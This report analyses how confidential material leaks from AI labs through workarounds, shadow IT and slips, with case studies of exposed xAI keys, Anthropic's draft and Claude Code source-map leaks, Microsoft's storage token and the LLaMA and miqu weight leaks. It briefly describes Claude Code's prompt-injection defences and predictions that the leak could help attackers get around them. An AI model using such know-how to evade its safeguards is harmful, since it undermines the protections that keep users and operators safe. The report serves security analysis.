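# Staff Shortcuts and Shadow IT as a Source of Leaks from AI Labs

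## What counts as a leak through convenience

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI train the most capable AI models. They keep much of their work confidential, partly to stay ahead of competitors and partly because governments have come to regard it as a matter of national security. Some of it gets out when an attacker breaks in or an employee sells it. Leaks through convenience happen in more ordinary ways, such as when an engineer moves files to a personal account to finish a job at home, a team starts using a chat app that the company never approved, or a researcher explains a result to a friend at another lab. People disagree about how much these leaks matter compared with theft and espionage, partly because they count different things as leaks through convenience.

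### What a lab has to hide

Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. That is too much to pass on in conversation, and sending it over a 100-megabit connection would take nearly two days. A lab can therefore keep its weights on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers.

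Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and findings that make training cheaper or models better, are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists four properties that affect how well a lab can guard one: its size and complexity, the number of people who need it for their work, the places where it is stored or known, and whether outsiders can infer it from how the product behaves. A tuning trick may take a few sentences to explain, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The RAND team sees no strong link between a method's size and its value. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in most language models, is a compact idea, and experts at the team's workshop thought such an idea could escape in an overheard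 phone call or a chat at a party. The same method may also exist in code, in an internal memo and in the memories of the people who devised it, so securing one copy does not protect the others.

Between 2012 and 2023, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold each year. A stolen method can't be run directly the way stolen weights can, so the recipient needs chips, data and engineers to use it. Someone who has those can apply the method to one generation of models after another.

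Source code is too long to recite but small enough to paste into a message. A credential is shorter still: a password, API key or token, often a single line of text, that opens a system. It is worth only as much as what lies behind it, and that can include the weights. (Security firms often call credentials "secrets". The word has its ordinary meaning in what follows: any confidential information.)

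People share plans and unannounced results mostly through speech and slides. Even the existence of a model can be a secret, since labs hold systems well ahead of anything the public can use, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives some idea of what people say aloud inside a lab. It announces charges against an engineer who allegedly hid a recorder in an executive conference room. According to the criminal complaint, meetings in that room often dealt with proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and contacts with governments.

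### Shadow IT, workarounds and slips

Shadow IT is software, accounts or devices that staff use for work without the employer's approval. *Shadow IT* (2023), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, includes examples that fit an AI company well: work files in a personal cloud account, unapproved messaging services, cloud space that developers set up for testing, and code in repositories that nobody manages. The centre says that staff rarely do this out of malice. They use unapproved tools because they cannot do a task with the official ones, and many do not realise that they are putting the employer at risk. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* (2026) reported that the centre has since extended the idea to "shadow AI", the use of unapproved AI tools for work. If an employee pastes confidential text into a consumer chatbot, the company that runs it may store the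 text or use it to improve the service.

Unlike shadow IT, which is a thing, a workaround is an act. Steven Alter's *Theory of Workarounds* (2014) defines it as a goal-driven change to an existing way of working that gets past some obstacle, and explicitly excludes accidents, mistakes and attacks by outsiders. The definition is otherwise broad enough to include both fraud and harmless improvisations that break no rule. For studying leaks, it is more useful to define a workaround narrowly, as a knowing departure from a rule or official tool in order to get work done.

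Workarounds and shadow IT overlap, and writers distinguish them differently. White (2023), in *Shadow IT*, a chapter of a book on workarounds, reports a view that a workaround tends to be one person's short-term fix, while shadow IT lasts longer and may serve a whole group. He adds that the IT department keeps oversight of a workaround on an approved system but not of shadow IT, a difference that matters more for security. In the narrower sense above, an engineer who borrows a colleague's login to an official system has made a workaround but has not used shadow IT. One who keeps research notes in a personal account, unaware of any rule against it, is using shadow IT without making a workaround.

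It is often unclear whether an employee knew the rule they broke, and so whether they broke it knowingly. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with staff of a large multinational and gave three reasons why people do not comply with security rules: they are unaware of the risk or the rule, complying is too burdensome, or complying is impossible. The interviews also revealed "shadow security", protective habits that staff devise when they think they cannot follow the official rules, so a worker who breaks a rule on purpose may still be trying to keep the information safe.

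A slip is an unintended error, such as publishing the wrong file, with no decision to break a rule.

None of these terms indicates whether an outsider obtained the secret. A secret is exposed when outsiders could reach it, whether or not anyone did; xAI and Anthropic have both had exposures without a break-in. An exposure becomes a loss when there is evidence that an unauthorised person obtained the secret. Exposure alone can be serious. For example, New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, warns that an organisation with sensitive data in an unapproved system could be in breach of its obligations before any incident has occurred. A loss does not always cause harm, since it includes cases where a security researcher finds a key in a public repository and reports it. When a secret is spoken, exposure and loss happen almost together because the listener has it at once, and there is usually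 no log to check afterwards.

### Sorting a leak

Most events can be classified by asking whether an adversary played a part before the exposure, whether the employee knew he or she was breaking a rule, what the motive was, and whether anyone unauthorised obtained the secret. The last question separates losses from mere exposures, and the first three divide events into five classes.

| Class | Adversary before the exposure? | Employee knew of the breach? | Motive |
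|---|---|---|---|
| Workaround | No | Yes | Getting work done |
| Slip | No | No | None; an error |
| Well-meant informal sharing | No | Often not, or only vaguely | Helping a peer, learning, talking shop |
| Deliberate disclosure or theft | Sometimes, as recruiter or paymaster | Yes | Money, a new job, grievance, conscience |
| Outside attack | Yes | Usually not, if an employee was involved at all | The attacker's own |

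A convenience leak in the narrow sense is a leak through a workaround or shadow IT. The broad sense adds slips and well-meant informal sharing. The table lists the case of the engineer who did not know the rule about personal accounts under slips, but a leak from that account still counts in the narrow sense because it went through shadow IT. Deliberate disclosure, whether by a whistleblower or a thief, falls outside both senses regardless of the channel, because its purpose is to get the information out.

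Leaks through conversation are hard to classify. Intelligence officers practise elicitation, which means steering an apparently innocent conversation so that the other person reveals more than they intended, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the target may never realise it. To a researcher at a conference dinner, a curious peer and a trained collector may sound exactly alike. The disclosure is informal sharing if the listener is a peer, but part of an outside attack already under way if the listener is a collector.

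Some cases are both a leak through convenience and an outside attack. Suppose an engineer copies an API key to a personal repository to work from home, knowing that company policy forbids it. The repository is public, and a month later a thief finds the key and uses it to copy training code from the lab's servers. The key leaked through a workaround, because the engineer's motive was work and no adversary helped expose the key. The leak was an exposure for a month and became a loss when the thief found and used the key. Copying the code was an outside attack, so the case belongs in both counts.

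Shares calculated this way can add up to more than 100 percent. Of ten leaks, six might involve a shortcut and seven an attacker, with three involving both. One person could then correctly report that convenience played a part in 60 percent of leaks, and another that attackers played a part in 70 percent.

Small changes to the story would change how the leak is classified. If the engineer meant to make the repository private but left it public, the leak comes from a mistake as well as a workaround. If the repository was private and the thief broke into the engineer's home account, the thief caused the exposure, although shadow IT still created the weakness that made it possible.

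Security specialists tend to classify all of these as attacks. The 44 "attack vectors" in the catalogue by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include the use of exposed credentials and of extra, less secure copies of data, such as notebooks that researchers keep on personal devices. This classification makes sense for planning a defence, because the defender wants to know every way in, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how the openings came about.

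### The claim that nobody needed to spy

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing the labs' algorithmic secrets took no dramatic espionage operation: "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and the labs kept material on "easily hackable SaaS services", ordinary commercial software that runs on another company's servers. He said many of the key methods could be explained in a short conversation. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months the labs would leak to the Chinese state the main breakthroughs needed for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.

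Only part of what he described is leakage through convenience, even in the broad sense. The rest is weak security that makes an attack easier. Party talk is informal sharing, unless the listener is an agent. Looking through a window is surveillance by an outsider, even if it takes little skill. Storing research on a commercial cloud service is neither a workaround nor shadow IT if the lab chose the service, and a spy would still have to hack it.

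The evidence was thin, too. *Situational Awareness* doesn't count leaks or name any method that a rival learned about at a party; Aschenbrenner referred to articles and rumours. The theft he described in most detail, at Google, was deliberate. According to the indictment, an employee copied source code into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to an account outside the company's network. A worker in a hurry might have used the same tools, so only the motive distinguishes this case from a leak through convenience.

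Much of the essay concerns state intelligence services. He believed that people underrate them and that protection against them was worth some loss of research speed. His remark about parties seems intended to show how low security standards were. He also wrote that people at quantitative trading firms had told him an hour's talk could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet those firms keep their secrets. This is evidence against the idea that secrets must leak if they can be told quickly.

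His account describes the labs as they were in 2024. Since then, the opposing view, that states and paid or planted insiders are the main danger, has become the more visible one. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited from the US intelligence services. In the filing before its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that people seek jobs there under false identities, and that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. In testimony to the US Senate in April 2026, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) named cyber intrusions and insider threats among the ways Chinese companies could obtain algorithmic secrets. The same concern shaped RAND's earlier work on weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises that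 work as covering 38 attack vectors and adversaries ranging from profit-seeking criminals to states. That emphasis is easy to defend for weights, given their size.

The hidden recorder at OpenAI is the most vivid recent case on this side, though it is still only an allegation and nothing public ties it to a state. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device in company conference room* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, and that the complaint gives no reason for the recordings. If the charge is true, someone ran a serious risk to hear what executives said in one room, which would be surprising if anyone could learn lab secrets by turning up at a party. But executives' plans may be more closely held than researchers' methods, and habits may have changed in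 two years.

Expert opinion gives some support to each side. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, who ranked human intelligence, the recruiting and manipulating of people, as the highest-priority threat. But the RAND team also includes employees who inadvertently reveal information in casual conversation or conference talks in this category, so the ranking does not separate spying from loose talk. The specialists also judged that the weakest class of adversary, roughly one person with limited expertise, a few days and up to $1,000, could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, because such attacks succeed mainly through the defender's own failures. These judgements concern what an adversary could do and do not measure how often such incidents have happened.

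The progress of Chinese labs cannot settle the matter either. Toner cautioned that Chinese researchers are innovative and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the idea that theft alone explains their advances. A rival may also arrive at the same method independently. Published cases are biased too, because a hidden recorder leads to an arrest and a public complaint, while a conversation at a party usually leaves no record. A count of known cases will therefore tend to overstate the share of deliberate theft, by an amount that can't be determined from the cases themselves.

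## Accidental exposures at AI companies

Since the start of 2025, confidential material from xAI and Anthropic has reached the open internet at least twice each without anyone breaking in. Outsiders could inspect the evidence, so these cases are better documented than most leaks. xAI's cases involved credentials, and Anthropic's involved plans and source code.

### Two xAI keys on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code in private or public repositories. A program that uses a company's AI models over the internet has to identify itself, usually with an API key. A developer testing such a program may type the key into the script or keep it in a settings file in the same folder. Uploading that folder to a public repository also publishes the key.

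KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported on 1 May that a member of xAI's technical staff had exposed a private key on GitHub. Anyone who copied the key could send requests to xAI's models as that employee. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for exposed credentials, found that the key gave access to at least 60 models that were private or fine-tuned (given extra training on selected data). These included an unreleased version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and a model named "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian thought that xAI had trained some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two other companies run by Elon Musk.

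GitGuardian's system had sent the employee an automatic alert on 2 March. The key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April. By then Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys had written about the leak on LinkedIn, and GitGuardian alerted xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to report the leak through its bug bounty programme, a scheme for outsiders who find flaws. A few hours later the repository was gone from GitHub. Neither xAI nor the employee replied to Krebs.

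The upload looks accidental, but the two months that followed are harder to classify. The alert went to one employee, who may have missed it, misunderstood it or put off dealing with it. If the employee understood it but kept the key in use because replacing it would have interrupted work, the later part of the exposure was closer to a workaround.

The key let anyone who had it query the models but not copy their weights. Caturegli thought that the answers of models trained on a company's private data might still reveal details of internal projects at xAI, Twitter or SpaceX. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, also warned that an attacker might alter a model or plant code in xAI's supply chain, but her firm reported finding only that the key allowed use of the models. Whether anyone besides the researchers tried the key could be determined only from xAI's logs, which the company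 has not published.

*DOGE Denizen Marko Elez Leaked API Key for xAI* (Krebs, 2025) describes a similar leak that followed on 13 July, when Marko Elez, a 25-year-old employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), uploaded a script called "agent.py" containing an xAI key to GitHub. GitGuardian flagged the key first. Caturegli found that it worked with at least 52 models, the newest created four days earlier, and emailed Elez. The repository was soon taken down. The key still worked when Krebs published his article on 14 July, and CPO Magazine also reported that it had not been revoked.

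Deleting a repository removes the visible copy, but the key still works for anyone who has already copied it. Only the company that issued the key can end the exposure, by cancelling it. Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies but was not on xAI's staff at the time, so a company's credentials can leak through people who don't receive its security training.

Krebs described the person behind the earlier leak as a member of xAI's technical staff in his May report, but as "another DOGE employee" in his July article. Both descriptions could be true of someone who moved between Musk's companies and the government, but the May report covers that case more fully and is better evidence. The model counts for these keys are not directly comparable. GitGuardian's 60 were private or fine-tuned models, while Caturegli's 52 were models "used by xAI", some of which may have been open to any paying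 customer.

### Anthropic's unpublished drafts

On 26 March 2026, the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan told Anthropic that unpublished files from its website were open to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted close to 3,000 files. Anthropic closed off access the same day. Neither the company nor Nolan said how long the files had been accessible.

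The files were in a content management system, the software staff use to prepare web pages before publishing them. Anthropic used an off-the-shelf product from another company. The system gave every uploaded image, PDF or draft a public web address unless the uploader changed a setting to keep it private. No page on Anthropic's site linked to the unpublished files, but the store behind the site required no login, so anyone with some technical knowledge could list the files and download them.

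Most of the material was harmless banners, logos and images left over from old blog posts. One file had a title that mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a PDF described a private retreat in the English countryside for the heads of large European companies. The most sensitive item was a draft blog post. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft announced Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had finished training and considered its most powerful so far. The draft also used the name Capybara for a new tier of models above Opus, which had been the company's largest. It described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to give defenders early access so they could fix their software before attackers had tools of similar strength.

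Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its own AI tools played no part. It described the files as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. That seems a fair description of their contents, since Nolan's articles mention no training methods, code or weights. But the company had to confirm the model's existence that evening, before it was ready to announce it, and so lost control of the timing, which is the main secret in a document written to be published.

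The number of people who found the store is also uncertain. Quartz reported that Nolan identified the files and that Pauwels and Roy Paz of the security company LayerX then assessed them at Fortune's request. Nolan, however, credited the two researchers with having "separately located" documents. If each found the material independently, others may well have done so too. Nolan added that AI coding tools now make it easy to crawl a public store and pick out patterns in its file names, so an unlisted address offers less protection than it used to.

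Staff here were using the company's own publishing system as intended, so this was not shadow IT. They made a mistake, or more probably many small ones, which were easy to make because the system published drafts by default unless someone took an extra step to keep them private.

### How a debugging file exposed Claude Code

Five days later, Anthropic had a larger accident involving its coding tool, Claude Code. The tool runs on the user's computer, passes requests to a Claude model and lets the model read files, edit code and run commands. Anthropic distributed it through npm, a public registry from which developers download software. On 31 March, a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, announced on X that version 2.1.88 exposed the tool's source code.

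Anthropic's engineers write Claude Code in the programming language TypeScript, across about 1,900 files with descriptive names and explanatory comments. Before a release, a program called a bundler merges the files into one JavaScript file, shortens the names and strips out the comments. The result runs normally but is very hard to read. It is also hard to debug, because an error message may point to the 40,000th character of a line in which every variable has a one-letter name.

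A source map links each position in the bundled file to the corresponding position in the original files, and it often contains the text of the originals as well. A developer can use the map to trace an error back to readable code, but anyone else who has the map can read that code too. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) compares the source code to a recipe and the published program to the finished dish.

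InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) explains how a source map can end up in a release. Claude Code uses a toolkit called Bun, which creates source maps unless a developer turns them off. The developer can keep the map out of the package by adding it to a list of files to exclude, or by listing the only files to include. A single command shows what a package will contain before it is released. As with the website drafts, the default was exposure unless somebody acted to prevent it. Apple made the same kind of mistake in late 2025, when it launched a redesigned App Store website with its debugging files still active, as Nolan noted in her article on the drafts.

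Accounts differ on where the readable code was. InfoQ and Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) wrote that the map pointed to a zip archive in Anthropic's own cloud storage, which anyone could download. CodePawl (2026), in *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map*, a post on a site for developers, held that the map itself contained the full text. Both may be true. The map was large enough, since 59.8 megabytes leaves over 100 bytes for each of 512,000 lines. If the archive was open too, Anthropic made a second error by leaving it in storage that required no login. (CodePawl's figure of 57 megabytes for the map is the same size in units of 1,048,576 bytes.)

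### Dates and copies

The registry's records, quoted in *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026), show that the faulty version, 2.1.88, went live on 30 March at 22:36 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). *Inside Claude Code* gives the same date, and the security company Penligent reports that Anthropic's public changelog does too. VentureBeat (2026), however, wrote on 31 March that Anthropic had released the version "earlier this morning", and NDTV also gave 31 March. The release came in the early evening in New York but on the morning of 31 March in Beijing and Delhi, which may explain NDTV's date.

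VentureBeat timed Shou's post at 4:23 a.m. in New York, or 08:23 UTC. By then the map had been available for nearly ten hours. Anthropic published the next version at 23:32 UTC on 31 March, about 25 hours after the faulty one. The download link for version 2.1.88 no longer worked by 5 April, though the exact time of its removal is unclear.

Withdrawing the package did little good, because people had copied the code to GitHub within hours. Estimates of the number of copies range from 1,900 to more than 40,000, partly because they count different things at different times. An early NDTV report gave 1,900 forks (linked copies that GitHub users make of someone else's repository), while *Inside Claude Code* put the figure above 40,000. Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice against one repository and nearly 100 named forks. The notice alleged that most other forks also infringed, so GitHub removed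 the whole connected network of 8,100 repositories.

That network included many legitimate repositories. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* explains that GitHub had also removed forks of Anthropic's official public repository for Claude Code, where the company collects bug reports. Anthropic then withdrew most of the request. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that the final version covered one repository and 96 forks.

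Anthropic named 97 repositories, which is a reasonable minimum for the number of copies. The figure of 8,100 is unsuitable as a count of leaked copies. The figure of 40,000 may be an accurate count of forks, but many people who fork a repository never open it, and others download the code without forking it. The exact number hardly affects whether the secret was lost, because Anthropic could not have recovered the code after the first few hours.

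### What the code gave away

The files contained Claude Code's roughly 40 tools, the permission checks around them, the system that manages the tool's memory, and the logic by which one agent directs others. InfoQ also lists several unreleased features found in the files, including KAIROS, a mode in which the tool would keep working in the background while the user was away. Developers found codenames for models too. The leak did not include model weights, and Anthropic said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* rightly objects to posts claiming that the company had lost all of its internal code, since only one build of one product had leaked.

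VentureBeat called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". A commenter quoted by InfoQ disagreed, saying that anyone who really wanted the code already had it. The bundled JavaScript had always been on users' computers, and it contained, in plain text, the instructions Claude Code gives the model. Axios reported that outside developers had already reverse-engineered the tool.

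The commenter has a point about the working logic, which a patient engineer could have reconstructed. But the bundler strips out comments, and some of these were sensitive. VentureBeat found comments recording that version 8 of the Capybara model made false claims 29 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for version 4. A competitor could not have learned that from the product. The unreleased features may be another exception. According to *Inside Claude Code*, several were behind switches set to "false" in the published build, and bundlers commonly discard code that can never run. If this one did, the map revealed features that the ordinary package did not contain.

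The leak also raised security concerns. Claude Code has defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. Another commenter in InfoQ's article argued that people who know where the defences sit can more easily get around them, and VentureBeat expected attackers to build malicious repositories to do so. Both were predictions, and neither source cited an attack that had used the leaked code. Some readers may have confused the leak with an unrelated attack that happened at almost the same time. For about three hours on 31 March, an attacker distributed a malicious version of axios, a separate npm package that Claude Code depends on.

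The leaked code included an "undercover mode" that told the model not to mention internal codenames, unreleased version numbers or company chat channels when it contributed to public projects. Anthropic had therefore tried to prevent its AI from publishing confidential details by accident, but its own release process let through a file containing the same codenames.

### A slip or a shortcut?

Whether the Claude Code leak was a convenience leak in the narrow sense depends on how the map got into the package. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Paz's view that someone appeared to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which would make it a workaround. Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed the safeguards. It publicly called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

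Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, explained on X that a manual deployment step should have been better automated (ITPro, *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*). He added that such mistakes are never one person's fault and come from the process, the culture or the infrastructure. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* reports that he also ruled out a bug in the tools and described the cause as plain developer error.

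Cherny's account is more credible because he knew the release process from the inside, while Paz inferred it from the result. Anthropic has a reason to deny that its staff evade safeguards, but its own explanation is also unflattering: the safeguards worked as designed and still let the file through. The two accounts also differ less than they seem to, because a manual step relies on someone remembering it every time, and a person in a hurry may skip it without deciding to break any rule.

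On this evidence, the leak was an accidental packaging error. It was not shadow IT, because Anthropic's staff released an official product through the company's official channel. An employee using only approved tools could have made the same mistake, so banning personal accounts or unapproved apps would not have prevented it. A check that blocks publication of any package containing a source map probably would have stopped the leak.

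### The earlier leak of February 2025

Nolan's article on the source code reports that an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its original code in February 2025, and that Anthropic then withdrew the software and took the public code down. NDTV, relying on the news site Odaily, attributes the exposure to a source map in the npm package. CodePawl adds that Anthropic purged copies from npm's cache, and that one user recovered the file from a text editor's undo history.

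Copyright notices confirm that the code got out. GitHub (2025) removed a network of 438 repositories after a notice from Anthropic filed under 10 March 2025. In another notice with the same date, which GitHub (2025) applied to a network of 15 repositories, Anthropic quoted a copier who said his project was built from code "extracted from the official Claude Code package". This fits the source-map explanation but does not prove it. Anthropic also wrote in that notice that its public Claude Code repository had originally contained more files than it did by March, so some of the code may have leaked from there.

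CodePawl also lists a leak around September 2025, which would make the March 2026 leak the third. InfoQ repeats that count but qualifies it with "reportedly". Axios counts two, and no other account gives any detail of a September leak, so this section counts only two. Two confirmed leaks of the same product in 13 months still raise doubts about the first fix. If a source map caused the February 2025 leak, Anthropic removed that file and its copies but did not make its release process reliably block the next one.

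### Microsoft, Scale AI and two sets of leaked weights

The longest exposure among the well-known cases happened at Microsoft. In 2020 its AI researchers published a GitHub repository with a link for downloading image-recognition models from the company's cloud storage. The link's access token opened the entire storage account instead of one folder. The security firm Wiz found the link in June 2023 and reported that the account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. Anyone with the link could also change or delete files. Microsoft revoked the token within two days of Wiz's report and said that no customer data had been exposed. This exposure was a slip, because the researchers meant to share only the models.

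Scale AI uses a very large number of contractors to prepare training data for other AI companies. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale routinely ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some of the documents were labeled "confidential", and some could be edited by anyone who opened them. Scale said it was investigating, and it disabled public sharing from the systems it managed.

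Convenience explains more at Scale than in any other case here, because a public link spares a company the work of managing access for thousands of temporary workers. But Scale normally operated this way, so contractors who used the links were following instructions. The practice was a workaround only if the clients' confidentiality labels count as the rule that Scale broke. That distinction made little practical difference to the labs, because their instructions for training models were on public pages whether or not their own staff had been careful.

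Model weights have also leaked after companies shared them with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a file that lets users download data from one another. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French lab Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it.

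In both cases the lab had given the weights to outsiders, and somebody then published them on purpose. These leaks count as deliberate disclosure, even if the motive was enthusiasm rather than money, because the aim was to release the model and not to get a job done. They therefore fall outside both senses of a convenience leak. They also show that the large size of model weights offers little protection once a lab has sent copies to people whose networks it does not control.

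### Classing and counting the cases

The table covers the nine cases above for which there is good evidence. A secret that only researchers or journalists obtained still counts as a loss.

| Case | Kind of secret | Class | Exposure or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft storage link, 2020–2023 | Credentials, internal messages | Slip | Loss, to security researchers |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Model weights | Deliberate disclosure by an outsider | Loss, to the public |
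| Mistral's "miqu", 2024 | Model weights | Deliberate disclosure by a customer's employee | Loss, to the public |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | Source code | Slip | Loss, to the public |
| xAI staff member's key, March–April 2025 | Credential | Slip, perhaps through shadow IT | Loss, to security researchers |
| Scale AI's documents, 2025 | Clients' training instructions and plans | Company practice, close to a workaround | Loss, to journalists |
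| Marko Elez's xAI key, July 2025 | Credential | Slip, perhaps through shadow IT | Loss, to security researchers |
| Anthropic's website drafts, March 2026 | Plans | Slip | Loss, to a journalist and researchers |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code, plans | Slip | Loss, to the public |

Seven of the nine exposures in the table are convenience leaks in the broad sense, which includes slips. In the narrow sense, which excludes them, three might be convenience leaks, but none certainly is. The two xAI key exposures would qualify if the repositories were personal and the employers had not approved them for work. The Scale AI exposure would qualify if its clients' labels count as rules. The Claude Code release would be a fourth if Paz's theory is right, but Anthropic's denial and Cherny's explanation count against it.

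Every row in the table is a loss, largely because of how such cases become known. The public usually hears about an open folder because an outsider has looked inside it. A company that finds its own mistake first can close the folder and tell nobody, so an exposure without a loss can go unreported.

Seven out of nine is not the share of all lab leaks caused by convenience, because the table leaves out thefts, attacks and alleged spying, such as the hidden recorder at OpenAI. The table also can't give a leak rate without a count of the companies, employees or software releases that could have gone wrong. Anthropic published four more versions of Claude Code within about four days of the faulty one. At that pace, the same mistake could happen in any of hundreds of releases a year, so two confirmed leaks could reflect a low error rate per release. A scan of a fixed list of companies, such as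 one that covered 50 AI companies, comes closer to measuring a rate.

Where people look also skews the mix of cases. Automated scanners search GitHub continuously, thousands of developers open every new release of Claude Code, and reporters probe the websites of famous labs. Nobody outside a lab can search its employees' private cloud folders, message threads or personal chatbot accounts. The table is therefore most likely to be missing leaks through workarounds and shadow IT, which would raise the narrow count.

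## What staff say about open access and informal sharing

Anyone could download and examine the faulty Claude Code package, but a conversation leaves no such evidence. When an employee passes a document to a friend, the only record may be in the company's private logs. Most of what the public knows about how labs handle algorithmic secrets day to day therefore comes from current and former staff, and from companies in dispute with them.

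Much of what becomes known about informal sharing comes out by chance. In 2025 the hardware start-up iyO was in court with io, the device venture of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the designer Jony Ive. An io executive filed a declaration to show that io's product was unlike iyO's, and mentioned in passing that he had talked to an iyO engineer who was looking for another job. Fortune (2025) reported that the declaration led iyO to sue the engineer. Without the first lawsuit, iyO might never have acted on the conversation.

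Staff know which files they could open, which chat channels their teams used and what their managers let pass, but they usually can't know who else opened those files or whether a rival learned anything from them. Many of those who speak out have left, some after a quarrel, and people who saw no problem have little reason to call a reporter. Companies have reasons to play down weaknesses, especially if they are planning a stock-market listing. Claims are most credible when staff and company agree, or when one of them admits something against its own interest.

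### One repository for most of the code

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) carries the fullest testimony, from five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who spoke to Reuters. Their account goes back to before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They said that most of the company's code sat in one shared repository, or monorepo, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and in Slack, a workplace chat service.

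A monorepo is convenient for engineers, who can search all of the code at once, reuse other teams' code and change a shared component everywhere in one step. The alternative is need-to-know access, in which each person gets only the information their own task requires and has to ask for anything more. Nothing in the five people's account suggests that staff chose the monorepo, GitHub or Slack without the company's knowledge, so this was company policy rather than shadow IT or a workaround.

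Some staff took their worries to senior executives and the board, and came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, made a similar point under his own name on X, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not hold all of its code, the model weights or other critical details of its models. Both OpenAI and one of the five people said the company has restricted access to sensitive work. It has also begun a wider security overhaul. Spokesperson Elana Widmann called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said it invests heavily in its defences.

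These accounts are more compatible than they seem. OpenAI assumed in its reply that a large shared repository exists, and a company that has restricted access must once have allowed more. The evidence for wide internal access is therefore good, at least for the past. It is much less clear how much valuable research that access covered. The five people called some of the visible projects sensitive, OpenAI said that critical details were elsewhere, and nobody outside can check either claim. The assurance about weights doesn't settle whether algorithmic secrets were exposed, since training code can reveal a method without containing any weights.

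The five also reported a belief among staff that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Staff were judging what could happen, and would not necessarily know if it had. Reuters did not name the five, so readers can't tell how many were speaking from direct experience, or whether some had already made the same complaints in public.

Wide access within a company increases the number of people who could let a secret out, though sharing it with colleagues is not an exposure in itself. Suppose 30 people know a method, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting it slip in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999<sup>30</sup>, or about 3 percent. If 2,000 people know it, the chance is 1 − 0.999<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 86 percent.

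These numbers are invented, and the second would overstate the effect of an open repository, because most of the 2,000 would never read the relevant files and so couldn't reveal what was in them. Open access probably adds only modestly to the risk of loose talk at parties. It adds far more to what a hostile employee, or a thief using an employee's account, can collect by searching. The size of the monorepo may once have deterred such people, but AI agents can now search it for them.

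### The recorder and the search tool

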